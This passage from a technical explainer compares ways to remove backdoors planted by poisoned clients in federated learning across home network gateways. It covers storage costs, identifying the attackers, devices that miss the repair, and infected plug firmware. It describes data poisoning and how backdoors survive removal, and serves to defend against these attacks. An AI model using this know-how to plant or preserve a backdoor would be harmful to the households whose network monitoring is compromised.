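Other recent tests show that removal can fail. In *FedCARE* (2026), two methods erased a backdoor completely, while two others left it working more than 25% of the time. Even a successful test may overstate how well the method works. *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* (2026) points out that the remaining clients' data often conflicts with a backdoor, so further training can help erase it regardless of what the repair method does.

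The options compare roughly as follows for the fleet of 100 gateways over a year of nightly rounds. The figures are estimates from the published settings, assuming a 60 KB model.

| Repair | What the server must have kept | Storage | New rounds by honest gateways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Every global model | 22 MB | Enough to relearn what was lost |
| Subtraction | A running total for each gateway | 6 MB | Enough to correct the overshoot |
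| FAUN | Each gateway's last ten updates, plus clean data | 60 MB | About 50 |
| FedRecover | Every update and global model | 2.2 GB | About 60 |
| Full retraining | Nothing | None | 365 |

All of these except rollback require a list of suspected devices. FLForensics could supply one from about 220 MB of records, if the server stored every tenth round. An operator has to decide before an attack what to log, since nobody can reconstruct missing updates afterwards.

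The comparison should also include the resources used by logging and by changes to training. *Not All Retained Clients Are Equal* (2026) counts traffic and computation over both training and removal, because some methods change training, and counting removal alone would understate the resources they use.

### Devices that miss the repair

A repaired model protects only the devices that install it. If each of 100 gateways is online on nine nights out of ten, about ten still have the poisoned model after the first night and about one after the second. A gateway unplugged for the summer keeps the poisoned model until autumn. The operator needs a record of which model each gateway runs, and a returning gateway should install the repaired model before it resumes monitoring or training.

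Attackers that the server fails to identify can also poison the new model. In the CIFAR-10 test where FLForensics missed two of 20 malicious clients, retraining without the other 18 reduced backdoor success from 17.4% to 5.6%. FedRecover gives missed attackers fewer chances, because they can only attack in rounds that use real updates. It matched full retraining in most tests with missed attackers, but did worse under FedAvg when the server had missed 40% or more of them.

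Excluding a gateway also doesn't remove malware from an infected plug behind it. If the gateway rejoins while the plug is still sending attack traffic, the gateway will learn that traffic again. Resetting the plug may not help if the malware came with the manufacturer's firmware, as on some BADBOX 2.0 devices, because the reset can restore the infected software. The household then has to replace or disconnect the plug before the gateway trains again.
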